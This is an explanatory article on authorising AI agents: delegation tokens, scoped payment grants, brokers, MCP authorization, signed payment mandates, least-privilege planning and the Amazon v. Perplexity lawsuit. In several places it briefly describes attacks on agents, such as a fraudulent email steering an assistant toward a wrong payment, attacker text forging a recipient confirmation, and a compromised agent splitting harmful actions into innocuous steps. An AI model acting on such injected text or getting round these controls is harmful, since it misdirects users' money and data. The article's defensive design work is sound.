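The `sub` field, short for subject, names Maria, whose authority the token conveys. The `act` field, short for actor, names the assistant. `iss` names the issuer, and `aud` names the one service that should accept the token. The last two numbers give the token's start and end times in seconds since the start of 1970, here 12:00 and 12:05 UTC on 7 October 2026. The issuer signs the whole token, so the payment service can detect any change to it.

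Without the `act` field, the same token would let the assistant impersonate Maria. The field has no effect unless the payment service reads it. If the service checks only `sub`, it will give the assistant all of Maria's rights within the token's scope, even though its log may record both names.

If Maria changes her mind and cancels the grant at 12:01, a service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until 12:05. A service that checks with the issuer on every request can stop at once, though each check adds a delay. South calls revocation largely unsolved where agents hold tokens that services verify without contacting the issuer. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security alerts between services, would speed up cancellation, but only among services that adopt it.

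### The intersection rule

Once a service knows both names, it still has to decide which of their rights apply. The safe rule is to allow an action only if every party with a say in it would allow it:

**effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ operator's policy ∩ task's grant**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, here the actions that appear in all four sets. The operator is the organisation that sets up the agent and chooses its tools, here Maria's firm. Surapani and colleagues treat the user, the operator and the agent as separate principals, partly because their rights differ. A user may ask for something the operator forbids, and the operator may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use.

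Suppose Maria may pay anyone, the assistant may pay only suppliers in the firm's address book, and the firm bars software from making payments above 1,000 euros. Maria's capped grant for this errand is narrower than any of these, so it sets the limit. If she tells the assistant next month to pay whatever is due, her grant will cover almost anything. The assistant still can't pay anyone outside the address book or send more than 1,000 euros in one payment, because the other limits still apply.

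Leaving the user's rights out of the intersection leaks data without any attack. Suppose Ines, the finance director, may read invoices and payroll, while Tom, a purchasing clerk, may read only invoices. They share an assistant, and because Ines uses it for payroll, the firm has given the assistant's service account access to both. Tom asks what the sales manager earns. The service account may read payroll, so the payroll system returns the figure and the assistant passes it on to Tom.

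| Who asks | Service account alone | With the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | Invoices and payroll | Invoices and payroll |
| Tom | Invoices and payroll | Invoices |

Taking payroll access away from the shared account would stop the leak, but it would also stop Ines from using the assistant for payroll, which she is entitled to do. With delegated identity, each request identifies the person the assistant is acting for, so the payroll system can refuse Tom's requests and still accept Ines's.

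The rule still fails if it covers only the rights of the person who asks. In South's example, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a company chat channel. The agent may read salaries because the CFO may, but everyone in the channel can see its answers. OAuth is designed for software that acts for one person, and South finds no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that all the readers share. The rule would have to replace the user's rights with only those rights that everyone in the channel has. Adding an intern to the channel could then prevent the agent from discussing most of the firm's finances there, and the CFO would have to ask in private.

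An agent's memory can also bypass the rule. If the assistant keeps notes from a session with Ines and uses them to answer Tom, it sends no request that the payroll system could refuse. The firm has to keep different users' notes separate or attach access rules to the notes.

### Proposals for authenticated delegation

In January 2025, South and colleagues described *authenticated delegation*, which lets a third party check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. A limit written in a prompt does not let the third party check any of this, because the third party never receives the prompt.

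Their design uses three tokens. The user's ID token is the ordinary one from OpenID Connect. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and may list its abilities and known limitations. A new delegation token links the two by referring to both. It also holds the scope of the task and either an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn the delegation token. Maria would log in to an identity provider, register the assistant there and sign the delegation token herself. A service that trusts the provider could then check all three tokens.

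In the token-exchange example, the bank's system confirms the delegation. Here Maria signs it herself, so she would find it harder to deny that she had authorized the assistant. But she needs a signing key, and if the assistant runs on her laptop and can use that key, it can sign a wider delegation for itself.

Describing the agent supports accountability, and it also lets a service adapt to the agent's limits. In one example, a doctor uses an agent that can read only text to help with a diagnosis. The agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it the full record, which includes a video assessment by a specialist. The agent ignores the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had specified that it could process only text, the portal could have requested a human review. This works only if the portal can read such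 descriptions and the descriptions are true.

The legal argument in the paper concerns *apparent authority*, the doctrine that a person can be bound by a representative's actions, even unauthorized ones, if an outsider could reasonably believe the representative had authority. The doctrine protects outsiders who can't check every representative's authority. South and colleagues argue that a service able to verify a delegation would have less need to rely on appearances, though they are uncertain how courts will apply agency law to AI systems.

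South and colleagues also concede that their design has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately at every service, as they do when setting up a new email program. Identity providers such as Google would handle every login and could track an agent from one service to the next. An alternative format, the W3C's Verifiable Credentials, lets an agent reveal only the facts a service needs and depends less on one central provider, but it lacks OAuth's well-tested tools for renewing and cancelling access. The paper supports its design with examples and an analysis of existing standards, which leaves open how well it would work at scale.

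The OpenID Foundation paper followed in October 2025, with South as its lead editor. It concludes that existing standards work well inside one *trust domain*, such as a company that controls its employees' logins, its agents and the tools they use. The company can register an agent through the same system that creates accounts for new staff, give it an owner and remove it when the work ends. South stresses removal because cancelling an agent's current token ends its session, but a compromised agent may be able to obtain another token if its registration remains.

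The standards fit less well when a task crosses company boundaries. A financial adviser's agent might need data from a client's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider covers all three, so each would have to accept proof of identity that another issued. Long tasks are also a problem. An agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits may work for weeks, far longer than an access token tied to one login session lasts, so it needs a lasting identity of its own, which is more valuable to steal.

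### Agent identity in late 2026

Standards bodies have mostly chosen to adapt existing standards. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, which sets no requirements, proposing a project to apply existing identity standards to software agents and AI agents, and asked for comments. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, a 2026 draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It treats an agent as a *workload*, meaning a running piece of software, and combines existing standards for identifying workloads with OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft is not a standard unless the IETF adopts and approves it.

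Workload identity replaces passwords and fixed keys with short-lived credentials that the infrastructure issues and renews automatically. The infrastructure can confirm a program's identity from where it runs. South points out that an outside company can't see into that infrastructure, so it needs some other reason to trust the confirmation.

Companies can already buy products that manage agents' identities. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in the directory that many firms use for staff accounts. An agent can work under its own permissions or with those that a signed-in user delegates. South describes such products as a way to find, approve and audit agents through processes like those for employees, but found in 2025 that different vendors' systems worked together only to a limited extent.

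Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources from 2023 to 2026 and found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. An identity product can supply the names for the log, but a company still has to connect the product to every service the agent uses.

### Unfinished tasks and locked doors

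A narrower identity makes some errands fail. Suppose the supplier has changed banks, and the assistant may pay only accounts on file. With Maria's login, it could have added the new account and paid. With its own limited access, it has to stop and ask her. This saves her 480 euros if the email about the new account is a fraud, but takes some of her time if it is genuine. Many services also offer no delegated access, so the user has to share a login or do the task by hand.

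An agent that identifies itself also makes itself easier to refuse. Websites have long blocked automated visitors to prevent abuse and mass copying of content, and South warns that they may block well-behaved agents too. One response is Web Bot Auth, a proposal under which an agent cryptographically signs its web requests so that a site can verify which company's agent is visiting. A site can use the signature to admit some agents or to turn them all away.

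### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, concerns an agent that didn't identify itself in this way. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. According to Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Comet runs on the user's computer, and the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this, and repeated the objection afterwards.

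The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant, which made the Assistant harder for Amazon to block. (South and colleagues consider such strings too weak for security because services can't verify them.) Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

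Liability under the federal law depends partly on whether the defendant accessed a computer without authorization. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. She found that Amazon had probably not authorized the access, regardless of the user's permission, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. On that reasoning, a user's consent isn't enough when the site's operator objects.

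On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban for a different reason. Smith held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, because the user had accessed them, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Amazon argued that those servers direct an agent that acts autonomously, unlike a browser that only displays pages. The court replied that receiving screenshots and sending instructions didn't by themselves amount to entering Amazon's systems. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

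The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The ruling is narrow. The court based it on who had accessed the site, so it did not decide whether a user's consent outweighs the site's objection. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or under the same law if it controlled the Assistant more closely. It also said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its users.

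On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

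The suit continues, and the consent question has no final answer. Amazon says the Assistant poses security risks, but the appeals court found its evidence for this weak. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents don't look at advertising. Whichever is right, the dispute shows that good identity practice can conflict with the user's immediate interest. Security specialists want agents to be distinguishable from their users, but shops can more easily block agents they can identify. As long as shops refuse agents that identify themselves, users will have a reason to prefer agents that don't.

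### A verified agent can still be wrong

The token with two names identifies the agent and the person it is acting for. Suppose the assistant misreads the invoice and sends 4,800 euros. The signature is valid, the token hasn't expired, and Maria agreed to let this assistant make payments. The log will show which agent sent the money and under whose grant, which helps with the investigation but doesn't recover the money.

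A separate identity doesn't shift the blame to the software either. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was held to be part of its digital infrastructure. A firm should expect to answer for what its agent does, even if the agent has its own name in every log.

Maria meant to allow a single payment of 480 euros. The intersection rule would have stopped the larger payment if the bank had known this, but the token's `scope` contains only `payments:create`, which specifies no amount or supplier.

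## How can a credential limit an agent to one task?

In the last example, the bank let 4,800 euros through because `payments:create` was the only restriction on what the assistant's token could do. An OAuth scope is a short string, such as `mail:send` or `files:read`, whose meaning the service defines. Scopes work well enough for coarse requests such as reading a user's profile. They don't work for a request to transfer 45 euros to one merchant, as Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), an internet standard for finer limits. A token with the scope `payments:create` leaves out most of what Maria meant:

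| Missing limit | What the token still allows |
|---|---|
| Recipient | A payment to an account number from a fraudulent email |
| Amount | 4,800 euros instead of 480 |
| Purpose | A payment that has nothing to do with the invoice |
| Number of uses | The same 480 euros twice |
| End of the task | More payments after the invoice is settled, until the token expires |

A bank could encode some of these limits in a longer string, such as `payments:create:supplier-17:max-500`. But it would need a new string for every combination of supplier and amount, and only software written for that bank could interpret the strings.

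### Limits on time, service and holder

Most access tokens are *bearer* tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. Someone who copies one from a log can therefore send requests that look legitimate. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen one.

This protection is weaker if the assistant's software also holds a *refresh token*, a second credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. A thief who gets the refresh token can keep renewing access long after 12:05. The bank can choose not to issue a refresh token for an errand that involves only one payment.

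Using the `aud` field to bind a token to one service limits the damage if a service is compromised. Suppose Maria's mail provider and her bank accepted the same token. An intruder at the mail provider could copy it and make payments at the bank. With separate tokens, the bank rejects the one meant for the mail provider.

An issuer can also bind a token to its holder by adding a `cnf` (confirmation) field that identifies a cryptographic key. The assistant's software signs its requests with the private half of that key, and the bank checks the signature. A stolen token is useless without the private key, but a thief who takes over Maria's laptop may get both. Holder binding also doesn't help if an email tricks the assistant into requesting the wrong payment, because the assistant's software will sign that request too.

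### Naming the payment

Rich Authorization Requests let software ask for structured permissions instead of plain strings. The request contains one or more objects, each with a `type` that determines which other fields it may have. In the standard's payment example, the fields give the currency, the exact amount, and the payee's name and account. The authorization server shows the user these details and, if she agrees, issues a token tied to those details.

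Maria wants to allow one payment of at most 500 euros to one supplier within an hour. The contents of her assistant's token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" },
  "cnf": { "kid": "invoice-assistant-key-1" },
  "jti": "grant-7f3a",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791378000,
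  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "supplier_payment",
      "actions": ["initiate"],
      "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE89370400440532013000" },
      "maxTotal": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" },
      "maxPayments": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

The type `supplier_payment` and the two fields that start with `max` are invented, and a real bank would have to define and enforce its own. The token is valid from 12:00 to 13:00 UTC. The bank can use its unique identifier, `jti`, to record whether the assistant has already used the token.

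With this token, the bank would refuse a payment of 4,800 euros, a payment to any other account, a second payment, or a payment at 13:01. But the token doesn't fully express the purpose. The bank could require "Invoice 1142" as the payment reference, but that wouldn't show whether the invoice is genuine or the goods arrived. The token also doesn't expire when the task ends. If Maria pays the invoice herself at 12:10, the assistant can pay it again until 13:00 unless she cancels the grant.

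Structured permissions can also grant more than their author intended. Suppose the assistant needs to read the address book and add a reminder to the calendar. If one object lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `calendar`, it grants every combination. The assistant could then change the supplier's account number in the address book. To avoid this, the software has to send two objects, one for reading contacts and one for writing to the calendar.

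Lodderstedt and colleagues require the authorization server to reject any object that contains a field it doesn't recognise. If the bank ignored an unfamiliar `maxPayments` field, Maria would think she had allowed one payment when she had allowed any number of payments within the total.

The standard has no general way to decide whether one grant is narrower than another, because each service defines its own fields. Deleting `creditorAccount` from Maria's grant might make it much broader, if the bank treats a missing account as permission to pay anyone. An authorization server can list the names of the types it supports, but the standard gives it no way to describe what each type requires. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way to publish these descriptions, so that developers don't have to arrange the details separately with each service. Until such a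 mechanism is common, an agent that uses many unfamiliar services will often have to fall back on plain scopes.

### Making a grant work once

The bank can check the payee, the amount and the expiry time by comparing the request with the token. To enforce `maxPayments`, it also has to record each use of the token, because the token looks the same before and after a payment.

Even if the service records each use of a grant, it could check two simultaneous requests before recording either one, and allow both. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the service check what remains of a limit and reserve it in one indivisible step. If the grant allows one payment, the first request reserves it and the second fails.

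Retries need a further safeguard, an identifier that stays the same each time the software repeats an operation. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the software can resend the request with the same identifier, so the bank can recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice. Conventional software usually repeats a request exactly, but an agent may revise its plan after a timeout and split the 480 euros into two payments of 240, each with a new identifier. The bank would still stop this under Maria's grant if it also counts payments against the grant's `jti`.

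While the outcome of a payment is unknown, the bank or the harness has to treat the 480 euros as possibly spent. Maria can cancel the grant to block a retry, but that won't stop a transfer already in progress. Spending limits are manageable when one bank issues the token and keeps the accounts, but much harder to enforce when an agent spends one budget at several companies. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of many actions is one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

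### Brokers that keep the secret

Some services offer only broad credentials. To keep such a credential away from the agent, separate software called a *broker* can hold it and use it on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has a copy to leak. Zhou and Zhang describe two recent designs. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential, and cancels session tokens if the user withdraws the authorization behind them. SUDP ties a user's approval to a standard description of one operation.

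With a broker of the second kind, Maria's payment might work as follows:

1. The assistant describes the operation it wants, a payment of 480 euros to the supplier's account.
2. Maria approves that description.
3. The broker checks that the requested operation matches her approval.
4. The broker uses its own copy of the bank credential to make the payment, and returns only the result.

The broker's credential may cover every payment Maria could make, but the assistant can use it only for the one she approved. Maria can therefore limit the payee and amount even though her bank doesn't offer those limits.

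The design has two main weaknesses. The broker holds powerful credentials, possibly for many users, so a break-in there could do far more harm than the theft of one narrow token. The broker also controls only the requests that pass through it. If the assistant can use a browser where Maria is logged in to her bank, it can make payments without the broker.

### Restrictions lost in translation

A user's limits usually pass through several systems before they take effect. Maria states them in words, software turns them into a policy, another system issues a credential, and the service checks it. A restriction can be lost between systems even if each one works correctly.

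In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records the content and the recipient, but the system that issues the credential converts the policy into a general permission to send mail. If the agent then tries to send the summary to Bob, the mail service sends it, because the credential is genuine and covers sending mail. Better verification of the credential wouldn't help, because the credential doesn't contain the restriction to Alice.

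Zhou and Zhang give a condition that rules out such losses:

**α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧**

- P is the approved policy, here "send summary S to Alice".
- M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy, here a token for sending mail.
- ℰ(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow, here any message to anyone.
- α translates each concrete effect into the terms of the policy. It turns a request to the mail service into "this content went to this person".
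- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, here only the delivery of S to Alice.
- ⊆ means that everything on the left also belongs to the set on the right.

The message to Bob is in the set on the left but not in the set on the right, so the implementation fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition covers everything the controls allow, not just what the agent has done. A log of good behaviour therefore can't show that an implementation meets the condition.

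The condition guarantees that no restriction gets lost, but not that the agent can finish its task. An implementation that blocks some permitted actions, or even all actions, still satisfies it. For limits on totals or order, the sets have to contain whole histories of actions. For example, Maria's policy allows a single transfer of 480 euros but not two in a row.

The translation α is hard to get right and easily overlooked. To check a payment, the bank has to know whether an account number belongs to the supplier. If the address book is wrong, a payment to a thief can pass the check as a payment to the supplier. Zhou and Zhang say that software can test the condition if the policy and the tool's effects are expressed in a simple enough formal language, the translation never misses a possible resource, and no effect can bypass the controls.

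Few tools come with descriptions precise enough for this test. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. These contracts would need updating whenever a tool's behavior changes, even if its name and arguments stay the same. For example, a new version of `read_mail` might start sending messages to an outside service for analysis, a disclosure Maria never agreed to.

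### The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules

MCP's current revision, dated 28 July 2026, uses OAuth and makes authorization optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers servers that clients reach over HTTP. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead, such as from settings stored on the machine. A coding agent that can run commands on that computer may be able to read the same settings, which is the kind of leak that a broker prevents.

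Over HTTP, the tool server refuses any request sent without a token. The refusal points the client to information about the server's authorization system and should also list the scopes the client needs. The client then asks the user for consent through the browser and receives a token. The token request must include a `resource` parameter that identifies the tool server, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient.

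The assistant can begin with permission only to read mail. When it first calls `pay`, the server can reply:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="payments:create",
                         resource_metadata="https://tools.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client should then ask for a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the missing one. This *step-up* procedure keeps the initial grant small, but each step adds permissions. After Maria's errand, the assistant has `payments:create` as well as `mail:read`, and it keeps both until the token expires or someone revokes it. If it has a refresh token, it may keep them for much longer.

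The specification lets a server choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments, so it could demand a separate scope for payments above 1,000 euros. But the specification uses bearer tokens and doesn't build on Rich Authorization Requests, so a tool server that follows only the core rules has to enforce Maria's payee, cap and single-use limit in its own code. OpenID (2026) likewise says that fine-grained authorization of MCP tool calls needs more than OAuth provides, and drafts a way to send each call to a separate decision service.

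MCP also forbids *token passthrough*, in which a tool server forwards the client's token to the service behind the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that passthrough can bypass security controls and make logs show the wrong source for a request. The server behind `pay` therefore has to use a separate token for the bank, much as a broker would. This keeps the bank token away from the assistant, but the bank token may allow more than the client's token does. If Maria's token for the tool server covers one supplier and the server's bank token covers all payments, only the server's own checks restrict her payments to that supplier.

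The July revision's authorization changes mainly strengthened how clients and authorization servers identify each other. An attacker who runs one authorization server may try to trick a client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. Clients must now check that any issuer named in a reply matches the one they expected. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), they must also keep the credentials for each authorization server separate. The revision also discourages the old self-registration method in favour of identifiers based on web addresses. These changes make a token harder to steal or misuse, but they don't narrow what `payments:create` permits.

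### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025, puts the details of a purchase into a signed *mandate*. Version 0.2 is the current specification, and further standardisation takes place at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. (Some descriptions of the first version mention intent, cart and payment mandates, but version 0.2 has a different set.)

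The protocol has two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each can be *open*, with conditions that a future purchase must meet, or *closed*, for one final purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. The purchase would go roughly like this:

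1. The agent repeats its understanding of the request. The user confirms it on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model, and signs open mandates with the conditions. These also contain the agent's public key.
2. When the price falls to 95 dollars, the agent assembles the order, and the merchant signs a description of it.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for this order. They contain a hash of the merchant's signed description, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
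4. The *credential provider*, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment mandate against the user's conditions. The merchant does the same with the checkout mandate.
5. If both checks succeed, the payment goes through, and the agent receives signed receipts.

If the user is available at the time of purchase, she approves the final order herself, so the agent doesn't need an open mandate. Whether or not she is available, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do the checks because it treats the agent as a potential attacker. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

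This design expresses far more of the user's intention than a scope does and binds the mandate to the agent's key, but its single-use limit is less secure. To prevent several purchases under one open mandate, AP2 forbids the agent to present another mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. A compromised agent might ignore this rule, so a credential provider that wants a firm limit must also record which mandates the agent has used.

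Together, the mandates and receipts can show what the user approved and what each company saw. AP2 provides them as evidence for disputes but leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others. A mandate can also be valid when its conditions are badly stated. If the user approves "running shoes under 100 dollars" and the agent buys a pair the user finds ugly, the signatures will still be valid.

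Maria's invoice doesn't fit AP2 well yet. The protocol's documentation describes initial support for cards and similar methods, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. Her supplier would also have to sign a description of the order in the required format instead of emailing an invoice. Even in online shops that use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), AP2 mandates apply only when both the business and the agent's platform support them. For an ordinary bank transfer, Maria still needs a bank or broker that can enforce her detailed grant.

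## Who decides which permissions a task needs?

A bank or a broker can enforce a grant of one payment of up to 500 euros to one supplier, but someone has to write that grant first. Maria could write this one because she knew the supplier and roughly what she owed. A grant is harder to write if she asks the assistant to find out why a supplier's deliveries keep arriving late, because neither of them knows at the start whether the answer is in her mail, the shipping records or the contract. A grant fixed beforehand will probably leave out something the assistant turns out to need, or include a lot of access it never uses.

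Organisations were bad at deciding which permissions a task needs before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

### A developer's fixed list

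In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses the agent's tools and credentials before anyone uses it. These permissions have to cover every task the agent might get, so they are broader than almost any single task needs. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be enough for this task but not for the user's next request, to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

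A developer can instead keep several lists, one for each kind of work. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives such lists by experiment. It runs tasks in a sandbox with some tools removed, records which tasks still succeed, and groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own tool list. A small model then assigns each new task to a role using only the task's description. When two roles seem about equally likely, the agent gets only the tools that both include, and the user has to confirm the rest, which happened in 6.8% of sessions. Across 325 benchmark tasks and 160 tools, the method cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and the agents completed 78.2% of the tasks. Those figures are averages over four models from 2024. Each role is also a compromise, because it has to serve the most demanding task in its group.

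### A policy for each request

Conseca, a framework described in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), writes a new policy for every request:

1. A policy generator reads the user's request, the documentation of the tools, and any context that the developer has marked as trusted.
2. It produces a policy for this task alone.
3. The agent proposes an action, and deterministic code compares it with the policy.
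4. If the policy allows the action, the action goes ahead. If not, the agent receives the reason and can propose something else or ask the user to confirm.

The generator never reads untrusted material, so a sentence hidden in a supplier's email can't widen the policy. But this separation limits how narrow the policy can be. If Maria's address book counts as trusted, the policy can restrict payments to the account on file. But the amount appears only in the email, which a stranger might have written, so the policy has to leave the amount open, take a cap from somewhere else, or send the question to Maria.

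*Beyond OAuth* (2026), which derives permissions from the wording of a request, runs into the same difficulty with tasks like "read this file and follow the instructions in it". The request doesn't name the actions, so the system stops and asks the user. The paper recommends that the agent look up the missing details first and then submit a request that states them, so "pay the invoice" would become "pay 480 euros to this account". The system can easily enforce that request, but the agent took the amount from the email, so somebody still has to decide whether to trust the email.

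Conseca has two further weaknesses, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Its guarantees assume that the policy generator, itself an AI component, produces safe policies. An agent that an attacker has taken over can also anticipate the policy and propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together do damage.

### The smallest set that covers a plan

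MiniScope, the credential-holding broker described above, also chooses permissions. It starts from the agent's proposed plan, which is much more detailed than the request. Suppose the plan is to read the supplier's email and later send a confirmation, and the mail provider offers three permissions. `mail.read` covers reading, `mail.send` covers sending, and `mail.full` covers reading, sending and deleting. Either `mail.full` or the other two together would be enough, but MiniScope would pick the pair because it doesn't allow deletion.

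When an agent has many tools with overlapping permissions, software can compute which permissions a task needs. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, explains that MiniScope works out which permissions contain others, assigns weights to them, and searches for the set with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. The user then approves the result. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, report that the system adds only 1–6% to an agent's response time and keeps permissions much smaller than a language-model baseline does.

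A set of permissions can be minimal for a plan even if the plan is needlessly intrusive. If the agent plans to upload Maria's invoice to an outside service, the plan requires permission to upload it, so a solver that takes the plan as given will include that permission.

### The plan comes first

For this reason Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. They state the aim as:

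**find π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G**

- g is the goal, here a paid invoice.
- Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach the goal with at least quality q.
- π is one of those plans.
- A(π) is the set of permissions that the plan needs.
- G is the set of permissions available under the current grant.

Suppose the invoice arrives as a scanned image. Maria's grant lets the assistant read mail from the supplier, look the supplier up in her address book and pay it up to 500 euros.

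| Plan | Needs, A(π) | Good enough? | Inside the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the scan on Maria's computer, check the account number, pay | Mail, address book, payment | Yes | Yes |
| Upload the scan to a text-recognition service, check the account number, pay | The same, plus sending the scan to another company | Yes | No |
| Look up the supplier and pay a round 500 euros without opening the email | Address book, payment | No | Yes |

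Only the local plan meets both conditions. The last plan needs the fewest permissions of the three, which is why the formula includes a quality threshold. Without one, doing nothing would always qualify as the plan with the least authority.

If no adequate plan fits, the system can ask for a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result, or ask the user what she meant. If several plans fit, Zhou and Zhang would compare the access, disclosure, cost and user effort each requires. This comparison doesn't always show which plan is best. If one plan reads sensitive files locally and another sends less sensitive ones to an outside company, the choice depends on the organisation's policy.

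### Looking before acting

An agent often has to look around before it can compare plans. Zhou and Zhang suggest *staged authorization*, in which the user first permits limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan within the current grant, and requests any extension separately. For the late deliveries, the assistant might begin by listing the titles and dates of the shipping records. If three look relevant, it can ask to open those.

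Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) automate a version of this in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. Their software hides a risky tool from the agent until the next step needs it and a trusted source has supplied the required authorization. For example, an agent summarising an email can't see `send_email` unless the task also involves sending something and a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

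The software also prefers plans with less risky tools. It gives each plan a score, and the lowest score wins:

**score = number of steps + λ × total risk**

A low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk one as 1 and a high-risk one as 4, and λ represents how strongly the operator wants to avoid risk. At the default λ of 2, a single irreversible deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while three read-only steps score 3 + 2 × 0 = 3. If both reach the goal, the agent gets the longer, safer route because its score is lower.

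On a purpose-built benchmark, this method exposed no risky tool without authorization and still let agents finish tasks that required one. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when Iyer and Suresh Babu let an attacker's text mark a recipient as confirmed. The method also doesn't control how an agent uses a tool once it is exposed, so an agent with permission to send messages may still send the wrong one.

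A system that grants permissions in stages should also withdraw them in stages. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses the example of a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting over from one source file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. A contract written beforehand lists the second file as available on request. When the agent reaches the part of the work that needs the second file, a monitor called PORTICO grants access to it, then withdraws that access when the part is finished. The agent can request anything on the contract's list but can't add to the list, so it can't access a plausible-looking note about packaging that isn't listed. MCP's step-up procedure, by contrast, adds permissions without withdrawing them when the task ends.

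Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's APIs and found that an agent choosing the narrowest permission at every step ended up with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in about 99% of cases. Collecting permissions step by step therefore rarely gave the agent more than it would have needed under a single well-planned grant. Google's permissions are unusually fine-grained and well nested, though, and this approach might do worse with coarser ones.

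### Showing the planner what authority costs

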